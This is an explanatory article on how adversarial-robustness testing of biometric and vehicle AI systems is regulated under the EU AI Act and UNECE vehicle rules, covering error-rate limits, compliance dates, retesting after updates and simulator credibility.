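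Biometric testers have an advantage here because ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the error rates. The standard doesn't set a universal limit for them, but a buyer or government can set one, as the US government did in its 2025 comparison. Vehicle testers would first have to agree on what to count. One stop-sign pattern described earlier hid the sign in 57% of frames on average but would succeed in only about 15% of approaches at 30 mph. With a limit of 20%, the car would fail if testers counted frames but pass if they counted approaches. In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz still listed measuring robustness and testing the security of AI software as open questions.

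### The EU AI Act and the systems it leaves out

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, these systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, their makers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article specifies no test or acceptable success rate, but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. found shortcomings in these provisions and hope to help those writing the benchmarks and technical standards.

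Most of the systems in the tests above fall outside this duty. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the Act's list of high-risk biometric uses, which includes remote identification but excludes checks that only confirm a person is who they claim to be. The table illustrates this distinction with draft examples from the European Commission's *Biometrics* and adds the rule for cars.

| Use | High-risk? | Does Article 15 apply? |
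|---|---|---|
| Identifying a burglary suspect from security camera footage | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |
| Confirming a customer's identity at a bank login | No | No |
| Unlocking a phone with a face | No | No |
| Tracking a suspect by clothing colour and body outline | No | No |
| Detecting people with a thermal camera | No, if it only detects their presence | No |
| An AI safety component in a car | It can be | Not directly |

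A use outside the biometric category can still be high-risk for another reason, such as its role in critical infrastructure. But Article 15's robustness duty does not cover a bank's face check, even though agreed error rates exist for it. The duty does apply to a police face search, but there is no numerical limit on successful attacks.

The dates come from an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. Without it, the duties for systems like the police face search would have applied from August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028.

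Even in 2028, Article 15 won't bind car makers directly, because the Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law. The Commission must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules. The clauses appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* and the European Commission's *Article 109*. The European Parliament and Council expect vehicle law to include matching requirements "in due course", but give no deadline. Until then, member states may let makers test high-risk AI systems on real roads against the requirements of Article 15 and related articles.

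Older systems also get a grace period. If a maker has sold at least one unit of a model before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. A police force could therefore spend more than two and a half years after the duty begins using a face search system that has never met Article 15.

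The most relevant recent guidance, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), explains which systems are high-risk but not how to test them. A component can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, and "failure" includes a misclassification that leads to a hazardous control decision. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, so a system-level test is more useful than a detector's error rate. An AI system delivered as a software update can also be high-risk. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

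### What a pass covers

In 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre gave an early official warning against relying on a single test. Their report, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Hamon and colleagues, recommended repeating security assessments throughout the life of an AI component, because updates and new data can change how it behaves. The report also demonstrated computed attacks on sign recognition. In one, a sticker-like pattern made a model classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road". In another, the model detected more than 100 signs in a picture that contained two.

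They warned that adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to a model's training data, protects only against a limited set of attacks. Tests are limited in the same way. Suppose a maker reports that version 4.2 of its software stopped at a stop sign in all 60 approaches, ten for each of six printed patterns, at 25 to 35 mph in dry daylight. This result is evidence about that version with those patterns in those conditions, but not about version 4.3, a seventh pattern or a wet night.

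Even the narrow claim is uncertain. By the formula for zero successes used for the decal and the masks, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.9% across all six patterns and 26% for any one pattern. A certificate should therefore state the number of attempts as well as the software version, attacks and conditions.

A software update can make such a result out of date even if the hardware stays the same. Suppose a car passes a test against false lidar points, and the maker then retrains the lidar detector on new data and sends the new version to customers' cars. In the 2023 lidar simulations, false cars succeeded against one detector design 16% of the time when it was trained on one dataset and 100% of the time when it was trained on another. If the update had a similar effect, the earlier pass would no longer be evidence that the car resists the attack.

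UNECE requires vehicle makers to notify the approval authority of any change that affects a vehicle's technical performance in cybersecurity. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or demand a new test report. UN Regulation 156 separately requires makers to check whether each update affects an approved system. But retraining a detector may look like a routine improvement, and the maker must repeat the attack tests to find out whether the detector has become easier to fool.

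### Simulation as evidence

The need to retest is one of the best arguments for accepting simulation. For example, a test plan with six patterns, five kinds of sign, three speeds, four lighting conditions and four kinds of weather would have 1,440 combinations. With three ten-minute runs of each, a track test would take 720 hours, or 90 eight-hour days, and the team would have to wait for the right weather. A simulator could run the whole plan overnight on enough computers and repeat it under the same conditions after every update.

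Running more simulations doesn't correct an error in the simulator. If an attack succeeds in 1% of 100,000 independent simulated runs, the random uncertainty is only about ±0.06 percentage points. But AdvScene's simulated views overestimated real attack success by 15 to 17 percentage points at distances beyond 3 metres. A simulator that underestimated success by that much would hide a serious weakness.

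The EU's 2022 approval rules for automated driving systems address this problem with a credibility assessment of the simulator. The assessment covers five properties, and the table shows how each applies to a patterned stop sign.

| Property | General question | Question for a patterned sign |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulator model, and what are the risks of relying on it? | Does it include printing, the lens and the exposure? |
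| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce real measurements? | Do simulated and filmed signs have similar detection rates at each distance? |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? | Do small changes in light or position have plausible effects? |
| Usability | Do its users have the right training and procedures? | Can another team repeat the test and get the same result? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the system and the driving conditions? | Did the maker check it at the speeds and in the light where the car will drive? |

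The maker documents the simulator, checks the code and calculations, and tests how sensitive the results are to each input. It then compares simulated runs with physical ones, using measures and tolerances chosen for the purpose, and estimates the remaining uncertainty. The authority reviews this evidence and can order its own physical tests.

This procedure is thorough, but it is meant mainly to assess safety in ordinary traffic. A simulator can reproduce braking behind a lorry very accurately and still simulate a depth camera that no repeating pattern can fool. For attack tests, the comparison with reality would have to include staged attacks. Regulation 155 has no credibility assessment, although the authority's test of a real vehicle partly checks the maker's simulations.

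The other objection is that the maker chooses most of the tests, and its risk assessment influences what the authority samples. If the maker rates patterned signs as a low risk, it may test them lightly, and the authority may then not test them at all. The same problem arises with track tests, but a simulator makes it worse because a maker can easily try thousands of scenarios and report only the favourable ones.

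An authority could reduce this problem by choosing some attacks and keeping them secret until the test. Regulation 155 allows this because the sample isn't limited to the risks rated high. But unlike the draft standard for injection attacks, the regulation doesn't require testers to go beyond the developer's list, so an authority could approve a car without testing it with a patterned sign.
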